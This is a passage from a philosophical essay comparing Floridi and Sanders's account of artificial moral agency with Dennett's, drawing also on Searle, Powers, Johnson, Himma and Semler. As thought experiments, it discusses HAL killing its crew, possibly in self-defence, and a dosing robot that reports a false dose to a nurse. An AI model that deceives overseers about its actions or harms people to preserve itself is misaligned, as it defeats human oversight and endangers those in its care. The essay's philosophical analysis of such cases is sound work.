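They then imagine watching a hospital through a security camera, at a level of abstraction that shows how interactive, autonomous and adaptable everything on the screen is. Two of the things they see, H and W, look after patients. Both are interactive because they record facts about a patient's health when someone is in the bed, autonomous because they decide for themselves when to change the room's temperature, and adaptable because they revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. H then kills a patient, and W cures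 one.

H and W are both moral agents by the criterion. Floridi and Sanders then add that one is human and the other artificial, and ask whether the reader can tell which. They never give the answer. The letters may hint that H is the human and W a "webbot", their word for a program such as an email filter, which would make the human the killer. But nothing the camera shows would reveal which one is human, so they conclude that anyone who counts one as a moral agent must count both.

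An obvious objection is that Floridi and Sanders chose a level of abstraction at which H and W look alike. An observer who could also question them might tell them apart within a minute. The case therefore works only if what the camera doesn't record is irrelevant to moral agency. Floridi and Sanders try to show this by answering the objections that a machine has no goals, mental states, freedom or responsibility. To the first, they reply that machines can have goals too.

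### The intentional objection

According to the intentional objection, a moral agent must mean to do what it does and know that it is doing it. Floridi and Sanders reply that this assumes we have access to the agent's mind, either from outside, as God might have, or from inside, by introspection. They accept that this is possible in theory but say that nobody can guarantee it in practice. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi later listed intentionality among the "very foggy ideas" on which he thinks ethics relies.

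Floridi and Sanders add that an agent's intentions matter only later, when we ask whether it is responsible for what it did. Someone who judges actions purely by their results could describe people as zombies without feelings or knowledge, and still count them as moral agents because they make others better or worse off. Similarly, Floridi and Sanders call a search-and-rescue dog a moral agent because it does good by finding a missing walker, even though the dog is playing a game.

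The point about access to intentions is weaker than the point about responsibility. Courts regularly decide what people intended without looking into their minds. If a nurse looked up the lethal dose of a drug, locked the door and gave a patient that dose, we would have good evidence that he meant to kill, and an observer could include these actions in her level of abstraction. Floridi and Sanders therefore have to rely on their claim that intentions bear only on responsibility, which is partly a proposal about how to use the words "moral agent".

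Floridi and Sanders say that H and W could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that a system is free enough if the same state can lead to more than one next state. But the next state may look open only because the level of abstraction leaves out details, so an observer who recorded more of them might find that neither H nor W was free in this sense.

### Morality as a threshold

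The criterion tells us which agents are moral agents, but not which of them are good. For this, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value. People choose a tolerance, τ, in advance. If f is the threshold function and x(t) stands for the values of the observables at time t, an agent is morally good at that level if

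f(x(t)) ≤ τ for every time t

and morally evil if it ever exceeds the tolerance.

For an email filter, Floridi and Sanders suggest measuring the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 2%, a filter that has sorted 12 of 1,000 messages wrongly (1.2%) is within it, while one that has sorted 25 wrongly (2.5%) is morally bad. In an earlier paper, they had counted even one wrongly sorted message as bad, but they thought this unrealistic for a filter that has to learn.

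The words "for every time" still make the test too strict. A single mistake among the first 49 messages would put the percentage above 2, and the filter would permanently fail the test. We could solve this by starting the count after a training period. Floridi and Sanders do something similar for a program that learns a game as MENACE does. They judge the program by how many games it needs before it stops losing, since customers would not buy a game they could win too easily.

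A percentage also treats all mistakes alike. One of the 12 messages might be the letter from the hospital that made the user miss an operation. If we decide that this letter matters as much as 50 ordinary messages, the value rises to (11 + 50) / 1,000, or 6.1%, and the filter fails. The formula applies a moral judgement that somebody has already made. Floridi and Sanders say that people set the tolerance by "exercising ethical judgements", but the function depends on such judgements too. For a hospital thermostat, they propose a function based on the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, so somebody must first decide how to measure well-being. For human beings, they expect thresholds to be only partly numerical and to rest mostly on consensus.

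### What Dennett requires

Dennett's class of intentional systems is so broad that he could hardly count all its members as moral agents. His 1976 paper *Conditions of Personhood* even includes some plants. Loggers in Maine told him that a young spruce "wants to spread his limbs", and one can trick an apple tree into blossoming in late autumn by lighting a small fire under its branches. He finds it useful to predict trees' behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, even though they have no moral duties.

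Dennett discusses six conditions for being a person, in the sense of an agent with rights and responsibilities. A person must be rational, and must be something to which we ascribe mental states and towards which we take a certain stance. For Dennett, any intentional system meets these three conditions. A person must also be able to take the same stance towards others, to communicate in words, and to be conscious in a special way. Each of these further abilities depends on the ones before it.

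A system that takes the intentional stance towards others is a higher-order intentional system. Dennett looks for evidence of this in deception. Peter Ashley wrote to him about a dog that wanted the chair Ashley was sitting in. Whimpering did not work, so the dog scratched at the front door. When Ashley got up to let it out, it ran back and took the chair. The dog seems to have wanted Ashley to believe that it wanted to go out. But it may simply have learned that scratching at the door makes Ashley stand up, and Dennett thinks we should prefer this simpler explanation. We would need the higher-order explanation if the dog had done something new, such as running to the window and growling.

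Some birds draw predators away from their nests by pretending to have a broken wing. Dennett counts such a bird as a second-order intentional system, although the trick is instinctive and the bird doesn't need to think about what the predator believes. Since nobody would blame or praise the bird, being able to deceive is not enough for moral agency.

Language requires more. According to Paul Grice, to mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend her hearer to recognise what response she wants, and to respond partly for that reason. This is an intention about somebody's belief about an intention, so it is third-order. Dennett gives an example that falls short of this. If he leaves china that his daughter has broken where his wife will find it, he wants his wife to believe something, but she need not notice that he had any part in it. He also thought that typing a program into the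 computers of 1976 was not communication in Grice's sense, because it worked whether or not the machine recognised what the programmer wanted. He left open the possibility that later computers might be different.

Following Elizabeth Anscombe, Dennett holds that responsibility also requires agents to know what they are doing. A man who flips a switch and unknowingly alerts a burglar can say why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the burglar. For Dennett, being able to give reasons matters because only those who can do it can be persuaded to act differently, and someone who cannot "listen to reason" about something cannot be held responsible for it. He adds Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons can want their own desires to be different. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes may argue with himself, threaten himself or offer himself rewards, much as he would with somebody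 else. Dennett thinks this must involve conscious thought, whereas the rest of the structure can exist without it.

Even together, the six conditions do not give us a test for being a person, because Dennett thinks personhood is an ideal that human beings only approach and that any pass mark would be arbitrary. He finds this most troubling when someone has done a terrible wrong. To show that the culprit is to blame, we show that he knew it was wrong and did it freely. But someone who could knowingly do such a thing falls so far short of the ideal that we may doubt whether he is a person, and Dennett says that nothing could settle the doubt. Floridi and Sanders also leave people to choose a cut-off, but only for deciding whether a moral agent is good.

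The philosopher David C. Wilson points out that Dennett has to ascribe these higher-order states for the same practical reasons that he ascribes simple beliefs, and that he does so explicitly, even for the moral stance. For Dennett, a moral agent, like an intentional system, is therefore something whose behaviour can be predicted by ascribing certain states to it, but the behaviour is much more elaborate.

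### Deep Blue and HAL

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer, HAL, kills an astronaut and three hibernating crew members before the last astronaut disconnects it. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which later appeared online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), Dennett asked whether this was murder. To convict someone of murder, a court must find mens rea, a guilty mind. Dennett notes that this requires certain purposes and beliefs but no emotions, so a murderer who feels nothing is no less guilty. He thinks that many existing programs have simple purposes and beliefs.

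In 1996, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their match. Dennett credits Deep Blue with the win, not its designers, because they did not find the winning moves. We may congratulate the designers, just as we may congratulate Kasparov's teachers, but nobody says that the teachers won his games.

Dennett does not think that this makes Deep Blue morally responsible. It could do nothing wrong on a chessboard, because it had no way to cheat. A human grandmaster might have to lose a game on purpose to save somebody's life, and we might blame him if he won. To face such a choice, Deep Blue would have needed to know far more about the world and be able to examine its own thinking. It did avoid searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built in that rule. It could not discuss its play or criticise its own methods. Dennett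 concludes that it lacked higher-order intentionality, which he considers necessary for moral responsibility. A 1996 draft of the essay cites *Conditions of Personhood* for this claim.

HAL has higher-order intentionality. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a fault before, so it notices that the fault is new and does not just react. It also assures Dave of its enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett thinks that anything that can say this sincerely can also say it insincerely. He adds that a moral agent needs some understanding of human life, though not much, since we hold people responsible even when they are very bad at imagining how others feel.

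Dennett then considers how one might defend HAL in court. It might have been insane, if the strain of the mission had upset whatever served it as emotions. Its training might have amounted to brainwashing, leaving it unable to be "moved by reasons", such as new evidence. Or it might have acted in self-defence. Dennett says that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than murder, because Dave removed its memory without destroying it. But HAL may not have known that it could be revived. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it, and so faced the same dilemma as a human in its place. Dennett does not reach a verdict, but it makes sense to look for excuses only if HAL could have been guilty.

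Floridi and Sanders use only the title of Dennett's essay. Near the end of their paper, they say that their method does not make everything an agent, so we need not worry about the morality of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. They find the question of who is to blame when HAL kills far more interesting. They answer that if HAL meets the three criteria, it is accountable for the deaths because it is their source, but it is not responsible for them. They do not discuss Dennett's conditions or the possible excuses. They also need a further argument that HAL is not responsible, because they say responsibility requires the right intentional states, and HAL, as Dennett describes it, seems to have them.

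### A fatal dose

Imagine a robot that dispenses a painkiller on a hospital ward. It reads each patient's pulse, gives a dose, and recalculates its schedule between readings. Over several months it has learned that a fast pulse usually means pain, so it responds to one by giving more of the drug. A new patient's pulse is fast because he is bleeding internally. The robot gives him 40 milligrams in an hour, when the most he can safely take is 10, and he dies.

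A nurse who has watched the robot for months has seen it respond to patients, change its schedule unprompted and alter how it chooses doses. At her level it meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency, and since it can kill or relieve pain, it is a moral agent. If the threshold function is the dose divided by the safe maximum, and the tolerance is 1, the robot's score of 4 makes it morally evil. For an engineer who can read the program, the robot, like the email filter, is not an agent, and so it is not a moral agent. The engineer might instead name the company that makes it, since Floridi and Sanders count organisations as agents.

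They would not blame the robot at either level. They think it would be ridiculous to scold a program, and compare changing one to building higher banks along a river, which prevents floods but does not punish the river. For artificial agents that do harm, they suggest repair, disconnection from other systems, or deletion without a backup, which roughly parallel social disapproval, prison and execution. They also doubt that we will always find a person to blame, since teams write software using components from elsewhere, other people maintain it, and programs may interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

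Dennett would probably call the robot an intentional system, because anyone who assumed that it wanted to relieve pain and that it believed this patient was in pain could have predicted the large dose. The robot, not the engineer, chose the 40 milligrams, just as Deep Blue, not its designers, found the winning moves. But the robot has no beliefs about what the nurse or the patient thinks. At most, it knew that it was treating pain, not that it was killing someone, and nobody could have talked it out of giving the dose. It is therefore not a moral agent by Dennett's conditions.

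That leaves the people involved. In a note to *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett says we can be responsible for results of our actions or omissions that we were unaware of but should have foreseen. Doctors know that bleeding speeds up the pulse. Whoever let the robot treat a fast pulse as a sign of pain, without limiting the dose, should probably have foreseen the danger.

The first robot in Dennett's files to kill someone would not count as a moral agent on either account. In 1981, newspapers reported that a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, had pushed a repairman against a milling machine, which crushed him. He had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. If the arm only repeated fixed movements, it was not adaptable, so for Floridi and Sanders it was not an agent at all. Dennett thinks the story reached a Philadelphia newspaper only because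 the public imagines that robots might have evil intentions.

Suppose the dispensing robot gives 40 milligrams and reports 10 to the nurse. Floridi and Sanders would still call it a moral agent. For Dennett, the false report might be a sign that the robot has beliefs about what the nurse believes. It might also be like the dog at the door, if the robot has merely learned that nurses interrupt it less often when it reports low numbers. To find out, we could put the robot in a situation where that habit would not help and see whether it invents a new way to mislead the nurse.

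### Machines or words

The two accounts agree on almost everything about the ordinary dispensing robot except what to call it. Both hold that the robot chose the dose and caused the death, that there is no point in blaming it, and that someone should repair it. Both also make responsibility depend on mental states. Floridi and Sanders call the robot a moral agent and Dennett would not, but they expect the same behaviour from it. Brey calls things that affect moral outcomes "moral factors", and argues that this is a sound alternative to describing artefacts as moral agents. Floridi and Sanders could adopt his term for the robot without changing any of their claims about what it did.

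Floridi and Sanders would reply that the word "moral" matters because we should be able to apply moral standards where nobody is responsible. Good parents, for example, correct children who are still too young to be responsible. Floridi and Sanders also point out that the international chess federation rates people and computers on the same scale. Of the 16 rules for members' behavior in the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of ethics, they find only one, improving public understanding of computing, hard to apply to artificial agents.

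This is a good argument for having standards, but it does not show that we need to call the robot a moral agent. Engineers set strict standards for bridges, and a bridge that falls short of them is defective but not immoral. Under Dennett's account, a hospital can still set a maximum dose and withdraw any robot that exceeds it.

The accounts do disagree about some machines. Suppose the hospital turns off the robot's learning after the first few months, and the robot then gives the fatal dose. Like MENACE once its operator stops adjusting the beads, the robot is not an agent for anyone who starts watching then, and therefore not a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's criterion. For Dennett, turning off the learning changes nothing, since the patient still dies and the robot chose the dose in the same way. The accounts would also disagree about a HAL that could explain its reasons and give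 way to a better argument, but whose underlying rules stayed fixed. Dennett could hold it responsible for murder, while an observer at the level of those rules would have to agree with Floridi and Sanders that there was no agent to judge.

Floridi and Sanders also disagree with Dennett about evidence. They leave mental states out, while Dennett looks for behaviour that we can predict only by ascribing higher-order beliefs, such as a new kind of lie, and for signs that a system changes what it does when someone gives it a good reason. An observer could apply these tests to H and W. If only one could say why it had acted, and only one would stop when shown that the patient was in danger, the two would no longer look alike. Floridi and Sanders could still say that this difference bears on responsibility and not on moral agency, but they could no longer argue that it was unobservable.

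Some philosophers would reject both accounts. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms cannot be accountable mainly because they lack sentience, which neither Dennett's tests nor Floridi and Sanders's criteria are designed to detect.

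## The objection that both accounts leave out real mental states

Véliz's objection about sentience is one of several that apply, in some form, to both accounts. These critics think that neither a well-chosen level of abstraction nor a successful prediction can make something a moral agent, because moral agency depends on what goes on inside it. They disagree about what a machine is missing. Some say its states mean nothing to the machine itself, some that it never intends to act, and some that it is not conscious.

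### Original and derived intentionality

Intentionality, in the technical sense, is aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. A book can be about Paris, but only because people wrote it in a language that they and others understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a sound is a word only if a speaker or a community of speakers has given it a meaning. Philosophers call such borrowed meaning derived intentionality, in contrast to original intentionality, which a state has in its own right, as our thoughts seem to.

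Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality. He imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer running a program does the same thing, so Searle concluded that it does not understand Chinese either.

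This directly challenges Dennett, because we could predict the answers very well by supposing that whoever wrote them understood the questions. It is a much weaker objection to Floridi and Sanders, who call a system an agent without claiming that its states mean anything. It would count against them only if moral agency required meaningful states, which they deny.

The philosopher John Haugeland set conditions for original intentionality that a machine might conceivably meet. He held that a thing must be able to reflect, whether on its own thoughts, someone else's, the difference between a true answer and a mistaken one, or values. A pocket calculator that shows 35 cannot wonder whether 35 is right. These conditions resemble those Dennett sets for moral agents, and Dennett counts Haugeland as an ally against Searle.

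### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett replies that nobody has original intentionality, so a machine is not missing anything that we have. His example is a vending machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and a metal slug sometimes puts it into the same state. We can call this a mistake only because the machine's designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. Its physical make-up would equally justify calling it a detector of quarters and slugs.

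Someone then installs the machine in Panama. For some years the quarter-balboa coins there were the same size and weight as US quarters, and vending machines could not tell the two apart. State Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and a US quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the meaning of even the first acceptance in Panama depends on the machine's history. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine for this job, the machine has correctly identified a quarter-balboa. If it arrived by accident, its acceptances mean nothing until somebody puts the machine to use.

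Searle could agree with all of this. Another critic, Jerry Fodor, told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Searle and Fodor disagree with Dennett about people. Suppose we secretly take a man called Jones to a planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses but belong to another species. Fodor would say that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he believes he is seeing a horse or a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones like the vending machine. Where more than one interpretation has good support, he says, there is no deeper fact to find.

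To make this more plausible, Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the 25th century and must sleep in a capsule until 2401. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Since you can't guide it, it has to make its own plans, and it may form alliances with other robots. One of them might persuade it to abandon you. On the critics' view, the robot's plans still get their meaning only from your wish to survive. But Richard Dawkins has described living things as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if serving as someone else's survival machine makes the robot's intentionality derived, then ours is derived too.

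Dennett admits that this looks odd, because people have wishes and genes do not. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without representing the reason. Hearts, for instance, spread because they pump blood, not because they beat with a pleasant rhythm. This explains well enough what a heart is for, but it is less clear that it explains why a thought about Paris is about Paris. One could accept that evolution built our brains and still hold that their states now have meaning in their own right.

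Fred Dretske took roughly this view of the robot. He thought it could not have original intentionality when first switched on but might acquire some by learning. Fodor objected that any line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the period in which the robot can misuse it would be arbitrary. Dretske gives learning some of the importance it has for Floridi and Sanders, but his reason is that it might determine what a state means, a question they don't address.

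### Reasons of the computer's own

The philosopher Thomas Powers agrees with the critics that a moral agent needs intentional states of its own, but he thinks a computer could have them. In 2013 he complained that discussions of computers as moral agents tend to overlook what must happen inside the computer. He rejected Floridi and Sanders's view that a moral agent can do without intentionality. He also rejected an approach he associated with Dennett, in which we adopt the intentional stance only as a practical way to interpret what a computer does. He wanted the computer to have its own reasons, and those reasons to cause its behaviour.

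He defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Following Davidson, he takes a reason to consist of beliefs, desires and the like. Suppose Smith kills Jones with a blow to the head. If Smith wanted to kill Jones and swung the weapon for that reason, he is a moral agent in this act. If Smith tripped and the heavy object he was carrying hit Jones, he probably is not, though he may have been negligent.

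Powers then imagines that a computer kills Jones. It contains one representation of where Jones is standing, another that he is to be killed, and a third that commands it to use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused the killing while the software was working normally, but not if a power surge caused it by switching circuits that the software did not control. For Powers, it does not matter how intelligent the computer is.

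One could object that the representations belong to the programmer. Powers replies by distinguishing internal intentional states from external ones, which people express in things outside their bodies. The handle of a well-made shovel reflects the size of a human hand, and the slope of a ramp reflects what a wheelchair user can manage. In this sense, every designed object is about something. Many philosophers assume that a computer's intentional states can only be external, but Powers sees no reason why it could not have internal ones as well. He thinks human beings are entirely physical, with no soul that would be impossible to design into a computer.

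Powers thinks that a computer's reasons would depend on its hardware and software in the same way that a person's reasons depend on the brain. But no particular pattern of nerve cells is a reason. If a neuroscientist scanned the brain of a man who had behaved strangely and showed him the images, the man would not learn from them why he had acted that way, because his reasons are beliefs, desires and plans. Powers therefore does not expect an engineer to find a computer's mental states by examining its circuits.

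Powers compares the computer to a child, who gets its genes from its parents and learns much from other people but still comes to have reasons of its own. The comparison shows that reasons can be ours even if their causes lie outside us, but it leaves open what makes a particular state the computer's own. Powers admits that his account is partly speculative and concerns future computers. He does not require them to be conscious, and he thinks they might be moral agents without being moral patients, a combination that Floridi and Sanders considered hardly realistic.

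### Whether Powers can avoid Dennett's account

Powers concedes that nobody can inspect another person's reasons directly. Our only evidence of why other people acted is what they say, write or otherwise show us. He concludes that it would be unfair to require us to examine a computer's inner states before we call it a moral agent, because we cannot meet that standard for human beings.

Floridi and Sanders start from much the same concession, but they conclude that we should leave mental states out. Powers keeps them, so the concession does not commit him to their account. It is harder to say how he differs from Dennett. To find out whether the dispensing robot had a reason of its own for giving the fatal 40 milligrams, Powers could ask it and check whether it treated other patients as its answer implied, but Dennett would do the same.

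Powers also cites Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who thought that chess programs already had intentions. Simon pointed out that such a program builds an internal representation of the board. But his evidence that it intends to win was the moves it chooses, and someone playing against it relies on the same evidence when taking the intentional stance.

Powers could reply that he and Dennett use the same evidence for different claims. He would be a realist who relies on outward signs, like a doctor diagnosing a virus from its symptoms. This position is consistent, but it implies that behaviour might sometimes mislead us, and he needs a way to tell when it has.

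Block's table machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, would be such a case. Its answers are sensible, but the reasons behind them seem to be the programmers', and we have to look inside to find this out. We would also have to examine the computer that kills Jones to learn whether its software or a power surge was responsible, since Jones dies either way. Powers is probably right that we would not see a reason in the circuits, but we can learn from them whether a representation, a stored answer or a fault produced the behaviour.

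If Powers admits this kind of evidence, he can distinguish his account from one that considers only whether predictions succeed. Otherwise he has to accept any ascription that fits the behaviour, and calling the reasons "genuine" adds little. Either way, his account differs little from Dennett's, since Dennett also came to hold that beliefs are real patterns and conceded that he would change his mind about a person who turned out to run on a look-up table.

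Powers also asks what evidence could show that a computer's inner states are not meaningful to it, and says he can think of none. But we have no such evidence about a lectern either, so his argument would apply equally to lecterns. Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing beliefs to it yields no new predictions, and Powers would need a similar rule.

### Intending to act

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from the same theory of action as Powers but concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. The theory sets five conditions: an agent has internal mental states, including an intending to act; it does something outwardly; its internal states cause what it does; its action has an effect; and the effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help. She thinks computers plausibly meet all of these conditions except having mental states. For example, an internal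 state of a computer can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and so harm the patient.

According to Johnson, computers lack, above all, the intending to act. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both see a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson thinks came from John's freedom.

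Some writers reply that certain programs are also non-deterministic, and therefore free in some sense. Floridi and Sanders made a similar claim about H and W. Johnson answers that we can't know whether a computer's indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. Her doubt is reasonable, but it supports only the conclusion that we can't tell whether a computer is a moral agent, not her conclusion that it never can be.

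Her positive view does not depend on that step. She holds that computers have intentionality because their designers set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Suppose a child is killed by stepping on a landmine years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns as it goes. Its designer may no longer know exactly how it works, but "it learns as it was programmed to learn". People who make or use such a program take a risk and act together with it. She therefore calls computers moral entities but not moral agents.

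Johnson argues that levels of abstraction are irrelevant to moral agency if they separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it and from the social practices around it. The level at which H and W look alike is one of these. This objection affects Floridi and Sanders more than the point about intentions does. Floridi ranks levels by how well they serve a purpose, and if the purpose is to decide who should answer for a patient's death, a level that omits the manufacturer serves it badly.

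Johnson objects to Dennett that speaking "as if" a computer had mental states stretches the word "mental" and makes it less clear what a moral agent is. Dennett could reply that a child learns as natural selection built it to learn, and we do not conclude that the child can never act on its own. Johnson relies on the difference between things people made on purpose and things that evolved. That difference matters when we ask who else is responsible, but it does not obviously show that a made thing could not also be responsible.

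### Consciousness

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* illustrates his two conditions, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, with people who fail to meet them. If someone else injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he has not freely chosen what he then does. Someone whose psychosis prevents her from understanding that an act is wrong does not deserve punishment for it. Himma thinks that both conditions presuppose consciousness, though neither mentions it, and that it would be irrational to praise or censure something that lacks consciousness, however sophisticated its computing.

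Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this, because they also see no sense in scolding a program. Himma's argument is a more serious problem for Dennett, who thinks a murderer who feels nothing is as guilty as any other. If blame is appropriate only for beings that can feel shame, HAL could not have been guilty unless it could feel.

Semler (2025) disagrees with Himma in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. She supposes that engineers want to build a robot that is a moral agent and can give it any ability except phenomenal consciousness. There is nothing it is like to be this robot, but it can still use information in memory and reasoning. Semler argues that it could have four abilities that moral agency seems to require.

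An agent without feelings could act for reasons, since we generally don't feel anything when we believe that Switzerland is a country or want a marker to write on a whiteboard. It could also have moral concepts. A robot that has never felt pain can know that people try to avoid pain, that pain changes how they behave, and that it is wrong to cause pain without good reason. We use much the same knowledge when we think about somebody else's pain.

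To respond to moral reasons, the robot would have to notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason and choose differently if the facts were different. Semler imagines a man called Aleks, who can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. A robot in his place could count the injury as a reason against the short route. It could also understand why an act is wrong, if this means it can follow an explanation, put it in its own words and apply it to a similar case.

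Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that if we learned no feelings had influenced a woman's careful moral decisions, we would not say she had ignored the reasons for them. Semler's reply is convincing about these decisions, but the woman is conscious in the rest of her life, and a critic could say that she learned what matters morally through earlier feelings.

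On praise, Semler replies that some kinds would be inappropriate for the robot, such as praise meant to make it happy, but that it could still deserve praise for helping a stranger because helping was right. Himma can insist that nothing deserves praise or blame unless it could care about receiving them. The two seem to disagree about what praise is for, and no list of abilities will settle that.

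Semler gives more support to Dennett than to Floridi and Sanders. She counts interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, among the theories on which belief doesn't require feelings, and her account of responding to reasons resembles his idea of an agent that can listen to reason. But she calls Floridi and Sanders's criteria highly revisionary and uses more demanding ones. An email filter meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria at the user's level of abstraction, even though it has no idea of right and wrong.

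### Whether to require mental states at all

Powers, Johnson and Himma all require moral agents to have internal mental states. Tollon, in *Do others mind?*, rejects this requirement because we can't establish that other people have such states either. Tollon proposes functional criteria instead, and concludes that a machine may one day be responsible in situations where no human being is, whether or not anyone can punish the machine. The argument supports Floridi and Sanders's decision to leave mental states out, but its conclusion goes further, since they do not hold artificial agents responsible.

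*A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) objects to Floridi's version of this reasoning. We never feel other people's pain, but it plays a large part in our moral judgements, so we shouldn't leave out mental states just because they are difficult to observe. Much of morality and law also depends on such states, as when we ask whether someone acted in good faith or from malice. This is a good reply to Tollon as well. The problem of other minds shows that we can't be certain about other people's mental states, but indirect evidence may be enough, and Dennett's tests for higher-order beliefs are one way to gather it.

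They also argue that Floridi's criteria describe behaviour rather than action. A program that selects job applicants may make decisions with serious moral consequences without understanding justice or harm. They conclude that such a program has a moral role but is not a moral agent, which is similar to Brey's idea of a moral factor. They add that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not give it a mind.

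Floridi never says that it does, and he declines to say what anything is independently of a level of abstraction, so this last objection only partly applies to him. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri take from Johnson and Miller a complaint that is harder to answer. They object that morality already has its own level, with settled concepts such as intention and responsibility, and that Floridi does not explain why we should leave it for another. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri criticize only Floridi, but they also hold that agency without mental states is only a metaphor. This would apply to Dennett too if the beliefs he ascribes to machines are not real, and he and Searle disagree about whether they are.

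Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds*, think that Floridi did not need to leave minds out of his account. They say he assumes without argument that a mind requires a brain or consciousness. They start from the extended mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea that human thinking regularly includes tools outside the head. They argue that if knowledge can arise from a brain, its tools and its surroundings working together, it might also arise from a system with no biological parts. They claim only that this is possible if the extended-mind view is defensible. Floridi and Sanders could then keep their three criteria and add that some agents that meet them have minds and can be responsible for what they do. This is close to what Dennett says about HAL.
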